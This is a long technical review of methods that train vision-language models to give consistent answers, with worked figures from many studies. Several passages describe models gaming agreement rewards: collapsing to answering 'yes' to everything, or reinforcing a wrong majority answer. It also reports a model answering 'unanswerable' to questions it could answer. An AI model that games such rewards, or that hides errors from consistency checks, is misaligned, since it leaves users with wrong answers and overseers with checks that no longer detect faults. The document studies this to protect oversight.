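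Subtracting Jing and colleagues' accuracy score from their consistency score gives the share of pairs in which both answers were wrong. The table gives percentages of their human-checked test pairs.

| Model | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 33.2 | 8.7 | 58.1 |
| 3B, after | 64.4 | 4.9 | 30.7 |
| 7B, before | 32.8 | 20.6 | 46.7 |
| 7B, after | 66.8 | 6.5 | 26.6 |

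A check that flags the pairs in the last column would catch about the same share of faulty pairs in the smaller model after training as before (86% and 87%), and a larger share in the 7B model (80%, up from 69%). Pairs that pass the check were also wrong less often after training. In the 7B model, the share that were wrong fell from 39% to 9%. This is the clearest case of repair among the newer models, and the check still worked afterwards.

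However, some of the gain may have little to do with vision. One question in each pair asks for "yes" or "no" and the other asks for one of two options, so random guessing would give a consistency of 50%. The untrained 3B model scored 41.9%. An older model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, scored 27.4% and answered both questions correctly in only 3.7% of pairs. Scores that low suggest that the models often failed to give one of the answers in the expected form, which training could easily fix.

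Jing and colleagues also trained the 3B model on the agreement reward alone. It still got both answers right in 61.7% of pairs, although the reward was the same for two right answers as for two wrong ones. It probably helped that, before training, the model got both answers right almost four times as often as it got both wrong. For the 7B model the ratio was only 1.6 to one, and Jing and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on it. The training also still relied partly on labels, because GPT-4.1's answers determined whether two replies agreed.

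It is less clear how much the agreement reward adds to the accuracy reward. Jing and colleagues reduced its weight from 0.5 to 0.3, which lowered the share of pairs with two right answers from 64.4% to 60.3%, but they never removed it entirely.

### Transfer to relations that training left out

If training on entailed questions taught a model to form one coherent reading of an image, the model should also become more consistent on other kinds of related question. But when Ray and colleagues trained a model on ConVQA, it got much better only at the logic questions. The share of commonsense sets it answered entirely correctly fell from 26.13% to 24.70%, even though the training data included some commonsense questions.

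In *IQ-VQA*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020) combined cycle consistency with the three kinds of follow-up question that Ribeiro and colleagues' program writes, training a model to answer a question and then a follow-up generated from its answer. They tested the trained models on follow-ups written by the program, on follow-ups of the same three kinds written by people, and on rephrasings, which they had not used in training. The figures are the percentages of these questions that a model answered correctly when its original answer was right.

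| Model | Program-written follow-ups | Human-written follow-ups | Rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 65.3 → 88.1 | 67.1 → 74.4 | 79.2 → 80.8 |
| BAN | 69.0 → 89.6 | 66.6 → 74.6 | 79.9 → 81.6 |
| Pythia | 70.0 → 88.7 | 70.9 → 76.6 | 79.3 → 82.4 |

The gain shrinks from about 20 points to between 6 and 8 on questions written by people, and to between 1.6 and 3.1 on the relation the models were not trained on. Even the larger gains may overstate what the models learned about images. When "Are there any birds?" follows a question about how many birds there are, the right answer is nearly always "yes". The trained models scored about 97% on follow-ups of this kind, and could have done so partly by recognizing the form of the question. Testing the models without the images would show how much they relied on this, but Goel and colleagues do not report such a test.

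Newer work mostly tests transfer to other images or tasks. *Logic Unseen* (2025) used logical relations in everyday images to train a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about video rose from 35.57% to 77.92%, which shows that the skill carried over to unfamiliar material, but not whether it carries over to unfamiliar relations.

Jing and colleagues tested a 3B model on V*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in images. Reinforcement learning on pairs of equivalent questions raised the model's accuracy from 64.39% to 80.21%. Ordinary training on the same pairs lowered it to 57.72%, even though it gave slightly better results on the equivalent questions, so the training method can matter as much as the data. Most of the improvement did not depend on equivalent questions, since reinforcement learning on 5,000 unrelated examples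 raised accuracy to 75.39%.

A model can also be consistent on one relation and fail completely on another. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) tested models on statements about images and the negations of those statements, which need opposite answers. On all three tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-72B always gave the same answer whatever the image showed, so it contradicted itself on every pair. It would have a flip rate of zero on rephrasings of these statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on up to 87% of pairs, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on fewer than 10%.

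Someone who wants to keep using consistency to check a model after such training would need to know what share of its wrong answers a check detects when it uses a relation left out of the training. None of these experiments measured this. Goel and colleagues came closest with their rephrasings, but they counted only questions the model had first answered correctly, so their scores cannot show how many of its wrong answers a rephrasing would still expose.

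## Training a model to agree with itself without labels

Training on rephrasings or entailed questions usually starts from questions with known answers, but label-free training doesn't need them. The developer collects several answers from the model, turns them into a pseudo-label, usually by taking the most common one, and trains the model toward it. This works on any unlabelled image, including those that users submit. It also removes the main safeguard of the earlier methods, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the full reward.

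### Adapting the model to each question

Chou and colleagues tested their method on MM-R³, a benchmark that supplies reworded, restyled and partly covered variants. For each question, the method has five steps:

1. Put every variant to the model and record the answers.
2. Group the answers that have nearly the same text, and take the most frequent answer in the largest group as the pseudo-label.
3. Change the model's last layer slightly, to reduce both the disagreement between variants and their distance from the pseudo-label.
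4. Put the variants to the model again, and measure how similar the answers now are to each other and to the pseudo-label.
5. Make up to four such changes, then keep the stage at which the answers were most similar.

Step 3 uses two losses. For the agreement loss, Chou and colleagues average the model's raw scores for every possible word over the length of an answer and convert the averages to probabilities. If *p* and *q* are the resulting distributions for two variants, the loss for that pair is

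H(*p*, *q*) + H(*q*, *p*), where H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

and the sum runs over all words *w*. This loss reaches zero only when both variants put all their probability on the same word, so it rewards confidence as well as agreement. Two variants that each give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 agree perfectly but have a loss of 1.39. If both move to 0.9 for "yes", the loss falls to 0.65, and it falls just as far if both move to 0.9 for "no".

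The pseudo-label loss is the ordinary training loss with the pseudo-label in place of the correct answer, and it produces most of the improvement. In a test with rewordings on the open model LLaVA-Next, the agreement loss alone raised consistency only from 52.3 to 52.9 and lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 59.5. The pseudo-label loss alone raised consistency to 85.6 and accuracy to 66.7. But when every variant gets a different answer, each group has one member, so the choice of pseudo-label is arbitrary.

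The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL. Consistency is the percentage of answer pairs with similar meanings.

| Variants | Consistency | Accuracy | Similarity to correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 65.8 → 93.6 | 66.7 → 72.1 | 79.7 → 83.3 |
| Restyled pictures | 61.7 → 99.1 | 21.1 → 22.6 | 39.3 → 46.4 |
| Partly covered objects | 34.6 → 99.5 | 29.1 → 30.4 | 40.0 → 53.0 |

Adapting to rewordings made the model more accurate as well as more consistent. Accuracy also improved on ordinary questions in OK-VQA, where adapting to three rewordings raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the original wording from 54.1% to 58.6%, although the older LLaVA 1.5 lost about a point. Adapting to restyled pictures raised consistency by 37 points and accuracy by 1.5.

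The strict scoring may hide some of the improvement. Chou and colleagues count an answer as right only if its text closely matches the correct answer, so "man" is wrong when the correct answer is "person". They therefore also compare the meanings of the two answers, using numerical encodings. Similarity in meaning rose by about 7 points on restyled pictures, which suggests that some answers improved without matching the correct text.

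But a wrong answer on a related subject also gets some credit, so a similarity of 46.4 does not mean that 46.4% of the answers were right. The measure can also be unstable. Before adaptation, LLaVA-Next's similarity on partly covered objects was 27.4 in the main test but 52.0 when Chou and colleagues changed the randomness of its output, while its accuracy stayed at about 30%. Adaptation raised the similarity to 50.8 in the main test, a gain of about 23 points, and to 53.8 with the changed randomness, a gain of only about 2.

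### What adaptation leaves for the check

These figures limit the share of faulty answer pairs that a consistency check can catch in the adapted model. With restyled pictures, fewer than 1% of answer pairs still disagree, yet at least 77% contain a wrong answer by strict matching. A check that flags disagreement can therefore catch at most about 1% of the faulty pairs, down from a limit of 49% before adaptation. Even if half of the adapted model's answers were really right, the check would catch fewer than 2% of the faulty pairs. With rewordings, the limit after adaptation is about 23%.

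A user can avoid this loss by saving the answers from step 1. If the software restores the original weights before each new question, those answers come from a model that nobody has trained to agree with itself, so disagreement among them is still a sign that the answer may be wrong. The user could then read the adapted answer and check whether the earlier ones disagree.

The rule for choosing a stage lacks this protection because it selects for agreement. When Chou and colleagues made a fixed number of changes to LLaVA-Next, its combined score for accuracy and consistency peaked at two changes and then fell. Choosing the stage separately for each question made Qwen2-VL slightly more accurate on rewordings than always making two changes (72.1% against 70.8%), but did not help on restyled pictures.

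Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy when adaptation was compared with labelled training. On partly covered objects, LLaVA 1.5 reached a consistency of 72.1 and an accuracy of 31.0% through adaptation, compared with 75.0 and 63.9% through training on correct answers. Labelled training had also taught the model an unfamiliar task, which adaptation cannot do. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may leave systematic biases in place.

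### Rewarding the majority answer

Pseudo-labels can also be used to set rewards in reinforcement learning. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the developer samples many answers to a question, rewards each answer with 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't, and trains the model to produce rewarded answers more often. Co-Reward, a variant that He and colleagues describe, rewards the model directly for passing a consistency check. It also samples answers to a rephrasing of the question, and an answer earns one point for matching the most common answer to the original wording and another for matching the most common answer to the rephrasing.

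Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the starting model's probability of answer *a*, *p*(*a*) the new probability and *r*(*a*) the reward. Training then maximizes

Σ *p*(*a*) *r*(*a*) − β Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another must leave the total unchanged. This means that *r*(*a*) − β log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) has the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

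*p*(*a*) ∝ *p*₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β)

Suppose a model shown an image of a snowy street answers "autumn" 50% of the time, "winter" 40% and "spring" 10%. "Autumn" is the majority answer, so it gets the reward. Training with β = 0.5 multiplies the probability of "autumn" by exp(2), or about 7.39, and then scales all three probabilities to add up to 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Autumn" (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
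| "Winter" (right) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "Spring" (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Chance that two samples agree | 0.42 | 0.79 |

If the model had started with "winter" at 0.5 and "autumn" at 0.4, the same rule would have raised "winter" to 0.88, and agreement would again have risen from 0.42 to 0.79.

One check flags an answer when a second sample differs from it. When "autumn" has the majority, this check flags 57% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones before training. After training, it flags 14% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, because "winter" has become the unusual answer. A flagged answer to this question is then more likely to be right than an unflagged one.

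The damage is less obvious across a set of questions. If the right answer has the majority on 70% of questions like these, and a wrong answer has it on the rest, the figures are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 47% | 65% |
| Detection rate | 63% | 32% |
| False-alarm rate | 53% | 15% |
| Wrong among passing answers | 47% | 31% |

The model is now much more accurate, and answers that pass the check are more likely to be correct, but the check misses about two-thirds of the errors. The user could have done about as well without training by taking the majority answer from many samples of the original model, which is wrong 30% of the time.

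### Fixed and moving reference models

The effect of repeating this update depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, analyze training on a single question, with the original model as a fixed reference. They prove that the initially most common answer stays the most common after any number of updates. If that answer is wrong, the right answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Choosing the most common answer after training is therefore exactly as accurate as majority voting without training.

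The proof assumes that each update reaches the exact maximum and that the rewards reflect the model's true probabilities. With a limited number of samples, another answer could win the majority by chance, but this is unlikely if the initial majority is large. If an answer starts with a probability of at least 75% and each round uses 32 samples, it has at least a 98% chance of keeping its lead through ten rounds.

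A fixed reference limits the harm. With plain rewards of 0 and 1 and a constant β, every round applies the formula to the same *p*₀, so "autumn" stays at 0.88 however often training repeats the update. If the developer makes each round's trained model the reference for the next, the factor of 7.39 applies again every round, and the probability of "winter" falls from 0.4 to 0.10, 0.014 and 0.002 over three rounds. The theorem does not cover a moving reference, but these figures follow from repeating the same calculation.

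Even a fixed reference may protect little in practice, because the penalty can be very weak. With β = 0.1, the probability of "winter" drops to about 0.00004 in a single update. Many developers also use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that takes a group of sampled answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

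As the model's answers become more uniform, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks, so dividing by it magnifies the remaining difference in reward. Kaya and colleagues show that this division is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. In the example, the probability of "autumn" would rise to 0.98 in the first round and above 0.9999 in the second, even with a fixed reference. Training on the question stops once all the samples in a group agree, because every answer then gets the same reward.

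### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. When training uses a majority reward and a weak penalty, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. Their proof uses a simplified model that can adjust each answer's probability separately. They also note that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

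They report that performance collapsed as training on majority votes continued. But the same kind of training raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-3B on 500 mathematics problems from 63.6% to 67.8% in their main results, about the same as the 67.4% from GRPO with correct answers. Both findings can hold if the main results come from a model saved before the collapse.

He and colleagues found this rise and fall in accuracy with every reward they tested that used only the model's own confidence or agreement. The point at which accuracy began to fall varied by method, and it depended more on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness than on the details of training. Training on a small set of questions avoided a general collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. With a large unlabelled set, the developer still has to decide when to stop,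 and agreement can keep rising after accuracy has peaked.

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward based on the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. At each step, they calculate which sampled answer the model gives the highest probability. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, a response's final answer was already the most probable at 82% of steps on average when it was correct, and at 24% when it was wrong. The reward is higher when the final answer is the most probable at more steps and when other answers stop being the most probable earlier.

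On the 500 mathematics problems, this reward brought Qwen2.5-3B to 68.2%, only two more correct answers than the majority reward. The difference between right and wrong reasoning is large enough to make a promising check, but it was measured in models not trained on it. By Goodhart's law, using this difference as a reward could make it a weaker check, in the same way as rewarding agreement between answers.

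### Majority rewards on images

Kaya and colleagues tested label-free rewards on BAGEL-7B, a VLM that can also generate images. They compared TTRL with TTRV, which rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency and discourages a wide spread of answers. They also tested their own method, SIMIT, which does not reward agreement. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions about images and the average relative gain across 17 benchmarks.

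| Method | Accuracy on image questions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.6 | none |
| Majority of 32 samples, no training | 64.7 | 0.41% |
| TTRL | 64.9 | 0.59% |
| TTRV | 66.4 | 2.07% |
| SIMIT, training on the whole test set | 69.4 | 6.39% |

Majority rewards caused no overall collapse, but TTRL improved little on simple voting. These results may somewhat overstate what a developer without labels could achieve, because Kaya and colleagues used validation data to tune the methods. They compared final scores, so accuracy may have been higher earlier in training.

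TTRL did badly on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. BAGEL often answered "unanswerable" even when the photograph contained the answer, and "unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2% of TTRL's training steps. In most steps all the samples agreed, so the model learned nothing. Of the few remaining steps, 79.3% still reinforced "unanswerable". A user who relied on agreement would have had no warning that the model was refusing questions it could have answered.

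On other questions, label-free rewards did correct some consistent errors. Kaya and colleagues separated the questions by whether the majority of 32 samples had originally been right. TTRV corrected 9.3% of the questions where the majority had been wrong and introduced errors on 2.0% of those where it had been right. The theorem rules out such corrections when a model trains on only one question, but this model trained on many at once, so learning from some could improve its answers to others.

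SIMIT corrected more of the wrong answers, 14.4%, but changed 2.0% of the right ones to wrong. SIMIT has the model invent a practice question similar to the user's, decide on the answer, and then produce an image to match. For a counting question, the model might choose "three" as the answer and then draw three birds. For charts and diagrams, which BAGEL draws poorly, the model writes instructions for ordinary drawing software.

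The model can therefore practice on questions with known answers even if it cannot answer the user's question. Some of the practice labels are wrong because the image doesn't match its intended answer. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged 12% of these labels wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for the other label-free methods. Those methods' mistakes were also concentrated on questions that the original model got wrong, where correct labels would have helped most. Kaya and colleagues did not test whether disagreement still exposed errors after SIMIT training, but the training never rewarded the model for removing disagreement.

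### How wrong votes can still improve a model

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give the strongest defense of majority rewards in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that calculations for a single question miss the main effect of training, because each update combines hundreds of questions and changes parameters they all share. A wrong vote on one question therefore has little influence, even on the model's answer to that question.

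TTRL raised the accuracy of a mathematics model's majority answers on 500 problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. The single-question account cannot explain this gain, because the accuracy could not have changed if training had only strengthened the existing majority on each problem.

They explain this by comparing, for each question, the change to the model that a correct label would cause with the change that the majority vote causes. The correct changes partly point in a common direction, and this common part grows in proportion to *B*, the number of questions in the batch. If the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with √*B*. In a large enough batch, the common part is therefore larger than the summed errors, however many of the votes are wrong.

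If the errors also share a direction, a larger batch does not remove them. The size of the misdirected part, relative to the correct update, then approaches

ε × (*s*ₑ/*s*_g) × √(ρₑ/ρ_g)

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, *s*ₑ and *s*_g are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct change for one question, and ρₑ and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the correct changes align across questions. The expression is zero when ρₑ is zero, whatever the error rate.

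Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for sampling noise, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the correct one was 1 within the margin of error for every model, so the two pointed the same way. At usual batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question itself. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

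Wilson and colleagues deliberately reversed some correct rewards and found that the pattern of the errors mattered, not just their number. When they reversed 20% at random, the update kept its direction. When they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine between the update and the correct one fell to 0.29. When they reversed about 31% by this rule, the cosine was slightly negative, so the update pointed away from the correct one.

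Majority-vote training also helped on problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was originally wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that were originally right became wrong. This is good evidence that label-free training can correct consistent errors as well as reinforce them.

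Even so, training on correct answers gave a better model. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, on the 500 mathematics problems after 20 steps.

| Reward | Single answers | Majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| Correct answer | 26.2 | 9.9 |

Majority-vote training produced 90% of the gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from single answers shifting to majority answers that were already right. This helps users who ask once but adds little for those who already take a majority vote.

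Agreement also became a worse guide to accuracy. At the start of training, the share of answers that matched the majority was 9 points higher than the share that were right. This gap grew to 15 points with majority rewards but stayed at 9 or 10 with correct rewards. Wilson and colleagues did not measure detection rates, but we would expect the gap to grow if more of the remaining errors were consistent.

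How far their argument applies to images depends on what kinds of errors VLMs make. They trained only one model, briefly, on mathematics without images. Over the nine steps they analyzed, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated ones would. They expect majority rewards to fail where many questions share a misconception or where training repeats the same questions many times. BAGEL's tendency to answer "unanswerable" looks like such a shared error, because the wrong votes on many photographs all reinforce the same word.

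The defense does not apply to Chou and colleagues' method. Each update uses variants of a single question, so the batch has no other questions to outweigh a wrong pseudo-label.

### Tying the reward for agreement to correct answers

A developer with some labelled questions can reward agreement according to whether the answers are right. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* does this with a method called ACRE for multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The model reasons about a question and picks an option. The training software then shuffles the options and has the model choose again, using the reasoning it has already written. In addition to the ordinary reward for a right first answer, the model receives:

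| The two answers | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Same, both right | 1 |
| Different, one right | 0.9 |
| Same, both wrong | 0.3 |
| Different, both wrong | 0 |

ACRE therefore still gives a small reward, 0.3, for answers that are consistent but wrong. On MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos, this setting gave an accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 64.3% with no reward for such answers and 62.9% with a reward of 0.5. The developers suggest that a small reward for agreement stabilizes learning. But the differences are small, and the developers compared the settings on one of the benchmarks they also use to report their results, so the advantage of 0.3 over zero may be due to chance.

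The answer key keeps this reward from favoring errors. If the ordinary reward for a right first answer is 1, a right first answer receives at least 1.9 in total and a wrong one at most 0.9. TTRL, by contrast, gives the full reward to a wrong majority answer and no reward to a right minority answer.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more accurate after training with ACRE than after GRPO training on the same questions without the extra reward. Its average accuracy was 63.7% rather than 61.5% on three video benchmarks, and 59.8% rather than 58.3% on two sets of mathematics questions with images. The gain in consistency after shuffling was much larger, from 49.8% to 74.6% on MMVU.

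Low consistency on this test is also weak evidence of an error. On TempCompass, another video benchmark, the ACRE model was right 71.0% of the time but kept its answer only 17.3% of the time when the options were shuffled, so at least three-quarters of its right answers changed. This is probably because the written reasoning often ends by naming an option, such as "C", and the model repeats that letter after the options have moved. A check that reuses the reasoning would flag most of the right answers on this benchmark, so a checker should have the model reason again from scratch about the shuffled question.

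## A chest X-ray model trained to ignore wording

MedGemma-4B answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" and "no" to "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same chest X-ray. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs, so the two questions mean the same thing and one of the answers must be wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan use this example in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, where they try to train the model not to contradict itself this way. They first trained it only to give consistent answers to rephrased questions, then added correct answers to the training, so we can compare the effects of the two kinds of training on one model.

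Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes MedGemma as a variant of the company's Gemma 3 model trained on medical text and images. The part that processes images was trained on chest X-rays and other medical images.

Sadanandan and Behzadan read the model's answer from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its first word. The margin is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no", so a positive margin means "yes". The question about pleural effusion had a margin of 8.75, and the one about pleural fluid had a margin of −0.625. If we count only these two answers, the probability of "yes" fell from 99.98% to 35%.

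### A loss that measures disagreement

The training compares the model's probabilities for two wordings of a question about the same image. Let *p* be the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the original wording and *q* those for the rephrasing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))

where the sum runs over the two answers. Swapping *p* and *q* generally changes the result, so Sadanandan and Behzadan average both directions to get a symmetric loss:

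consistency loss = ½ [D(*p*‖*q*) + D(*q*‖*p*)]

Suppose *p* is (0.9, 0.1) and *q* is (0.35, 0.65). Then D(*p*‖*q*) is about 0.66 and D(*q*‖*p*) is about 0.89, so the loss, their average, is about 0.77. With only two answers, the loss equals half the difference in the probability of "yes" times the difference in margins, which here is ½ × 0.55 × 2.82. For the pleural effusion pair, the loss is about 3.05.

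The loss is zero whenever *p* and *q* are identical. If a model always answers "yes", for example, both are (1, 0). The formula includes neither the correct answer nor any measure of whether the model used the image.

### How the model came to answer "yes" to everything

Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the model trained to agree with itself learned to answer "yes" to every question. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, which is chance level on a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan had expected this training to lead the model to the right answers.

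The simplified formula suggests why this is an easy way to lower the loss. Suppose training adds 10 to both margins in the pleural effusion example, making them 18.75 and 9.375. The margins are still 9.375 apart, so the model is as sensitive to the wording as before, but both probabilities of "yes" are now almost exactly 1 and the loss falls from 3.05 to about 0.0004. A general bias toward "yes" therefore removes nearly all the loss without changing how the model processes questions or X-rays. In the actual run, the margins also moved close together.

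The format of the questions made this collapse possible. In the MedGemma training, "yes" was an acceptable reply to every question, and giving it to both wordings always satisfied the loss. Jing and colleagues' 3B model did not collapse when they rewarded agreement alone, but no single word could answer both questions in their pairs, and labels helped determine what counted as agreement.

The test set had 79 questions whose right answer was "no", and the collapsed model would get all of them wrong in every wording. Its flip rate would be zero, so the check would detect none of these errors, and half of the answers that passed would be wrong. Before training, at most 19% of the answers that passed could have been wrong, because 135 passed and the model got only 25 questions wrong in total.

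Accuracy might not reveal the problem either if the test set is unbalanced. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that "yes" was the right answer to 81% of a set of questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. A model that always answered "yes" would be 81% accurate on that set and perfectly consistent.

Something similar occurs in released models. SAIL Lab, the two researchers' group at the University of New Haven, keeps a leaderboard of how often medical VLMs change their answers when someone rewords a question. Two of the lowest figures, both 0.8%, came from models that said "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions in a dataset. The lab excludes these figures from the models' averages.

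### Adding the correct answers

To prevent the collapse, Sadanandan and Behzadan added the ordinary loss on correct answers for both wordings. If *y* is the correct answer, then

accuracy loss = −log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)

and the total is the consistency loss plus λ times the accuracy loss, with λ set to 1.

With the same probabilities as before, if the right answer is "no", the accuracy loss is −log 0.1 − log 0.65, or about 2.7. Moving to a 99% probability of "yes" for both wordings removes the 0.77 of consistency loss but raises the accuracy loss to −2 log 0.01, or about 9.2. When the right answer is "yes", the same move lowers the total loss, so it should be judged by its average effect over a balanced set of questions.

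| Probability of "yes" for the two wordings | Total loss if "no" is right | Total loss if "yes" is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.35 | 3.51 | 1.93 | 2.72 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 9.21 | 0.02 | 4.62 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A model that always answers "yes" now has a higher loss than one that contradicts itself. Of all the constant responses, giving "yes" and "no" equal probability has the lowest average loss, but a model can do much better by telling the cases apart. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in both wordings has a loss of only 0.21.

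Even with labels, training can temporarily weaken or reverse a right answer. When "no" is right in this example, the model already answers the second wording correctly, with a probability of 0.65. The consistency loss pushes that wording's margin toward "yes" with a slope of 0.60, while the accuracy loss pushes it back with a slope of 0.35. If the two margins could move independently, the probability of "no" would dip to about 0.62, then recover as the first wording's error shrank. In the pleural effusion example, the gap between the wordings is much larger, so if there was no fluid, the model's right answer to the second question would change to "yes" for a time before training corrected both answers.

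*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) offers a possible substitute when there are no labels. Training a mathematics model on majority answers was much more stable when the pseudo-labels came from the original model and stayed fixed. Fixed pseudo-labels should also keep MedGemma from always answering "yes", since the original model answers "no" to many questions. But judging by the original model's accuracy on the test set, about one in six pseudo-labels would be wrong, and training would teach the model those errors.

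### Fewer flips without more right answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. Their main adapter covered layers 15 to 19 of the 34 in the model's language part and had 4.38 million trainable parameters, about 0.1% of the model's total. They trained it on 500 labelled pairs of questions for three epochs. The vision encoder, which turns the image into a form the language part can use, stayed frozen, so training could not improve the visual information it provides.

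They tested the adapter on 158 questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the American collection that also supplied the training questions, and on 250 questions from PadChest. Each set had as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. The last three rows are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| | MIMIC-CXR, before | MIMIC-CXR, after | PadChest, before | PadChest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
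| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| Questions with a flip | 23 | 7 | 34 | about 20 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 28 | 84 | about 77 |
| Highest possible detection rate | 92% | 25% | 40% | 25% |

The accuracy loss did prevent the collapse. On MIMIC-CXR, the trained model said "yes" 76 times and "no" 82 times, close to the true 79 of each. These counts and the total of 28 errors can't all be exact. Three fewer "yes" answers than the true count means that missed findings outnumber false ones by three, so the total number of errors must be odd. The PadChest percentages after training don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 250, so they may be averages. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall result.

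The fall in flips on MIMIC-CXR is too large to be chance. The average difference in margins between wordings also fell, from 1.63 to 0.33, so the model's confidence became steadier even where its answer had not changed. But the model did not become more accurate on this set, since correct answers fell by three while flips fell by 16. The three-point gain on PadChest is about seven questions, which may well be chance.

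These figures could hide an improvement, because accuracy here counts each question once, apparently in its original wording. Training would have corrected the answers to the rephrasings if the original answer was already right on most of the questions that stopped flipping, but would have made them wrong too if the original answer was wrong. The totals are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two. The first is more likely because the loss used the labels to penalize wrong answers to both wordings, but only results for individual questions could show which happened.

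Either way, the check can now catch at most seven of the model's 28 wrong answers on MIMIC-CXR, because only seven flips remain. At least 21 wrong answers would pass. Before training, as few as two could have passed, though the number may have been much higher, because some of the 23 flips were probably on questions the model got right.

Sadanandan and Behzadan did not report an adapter trained on the correct answers alone, so we can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the consistency loss. They say that in preliminary experiments, giving the accuracy loss more weight made the model less consistent, and giving it less weight risked a partial collapse. This suggests the consistency loss had some effect, unlike the agreement penalty that Li and colleagues added to their robot policy.

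### The choice of layers

Sadanandan and Behzadan chose layers 15 to 19 after searching the model for the source of the flips. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. In the pleural effusion example, feature 3818 in layer 17 had a value of 0 for the first wording and 268 for the second. When they removed this change from the model's activity, the second margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0 and the answer returned to "yes". This recovered 28% of the shift in the margin, compared with an average of 8% for ten other features.

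*PSF-Med* repeated the intervention on 158 flips, a different set from the 158 test questions. The intervention recovered 45% of the shift on average and fully reversed 15% of the flips. The feature therefore contributes to many flips, but much of the change has other causes.

It is less clear what the feature represents. In the training study, Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that it distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out, but its value was 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?", which asks about presence. In PSF-Med, they describe the same feature as responding to formal language and report values of 50 or less for questions of the form "Does this show X?", but in the training study "Does this show pneumothorax?" gave 296.

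The feature's location was also a poor guide to which layers to train. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared adapters on different layers, using 355 validation questions.

| Layers trained | Average difference in margins |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.30 |
| All 34 | 0.34 |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

Training layers 5 to 9 worked better than training the five layers around the feature. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that changing early layers stops the sensitivity to wording from developing, whereas changes to later layers have to correct it. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only consistency. A model that always answered "yes" with the same confidence would have a difference of zero and rank first, so the ranking doesn't show which adapter gives the best answers. All the adapters eliminated flips on the validation questions, but the one on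 layers 15 to 19 still had seven on the test set, so the validation questions may have been easier to stabilize.

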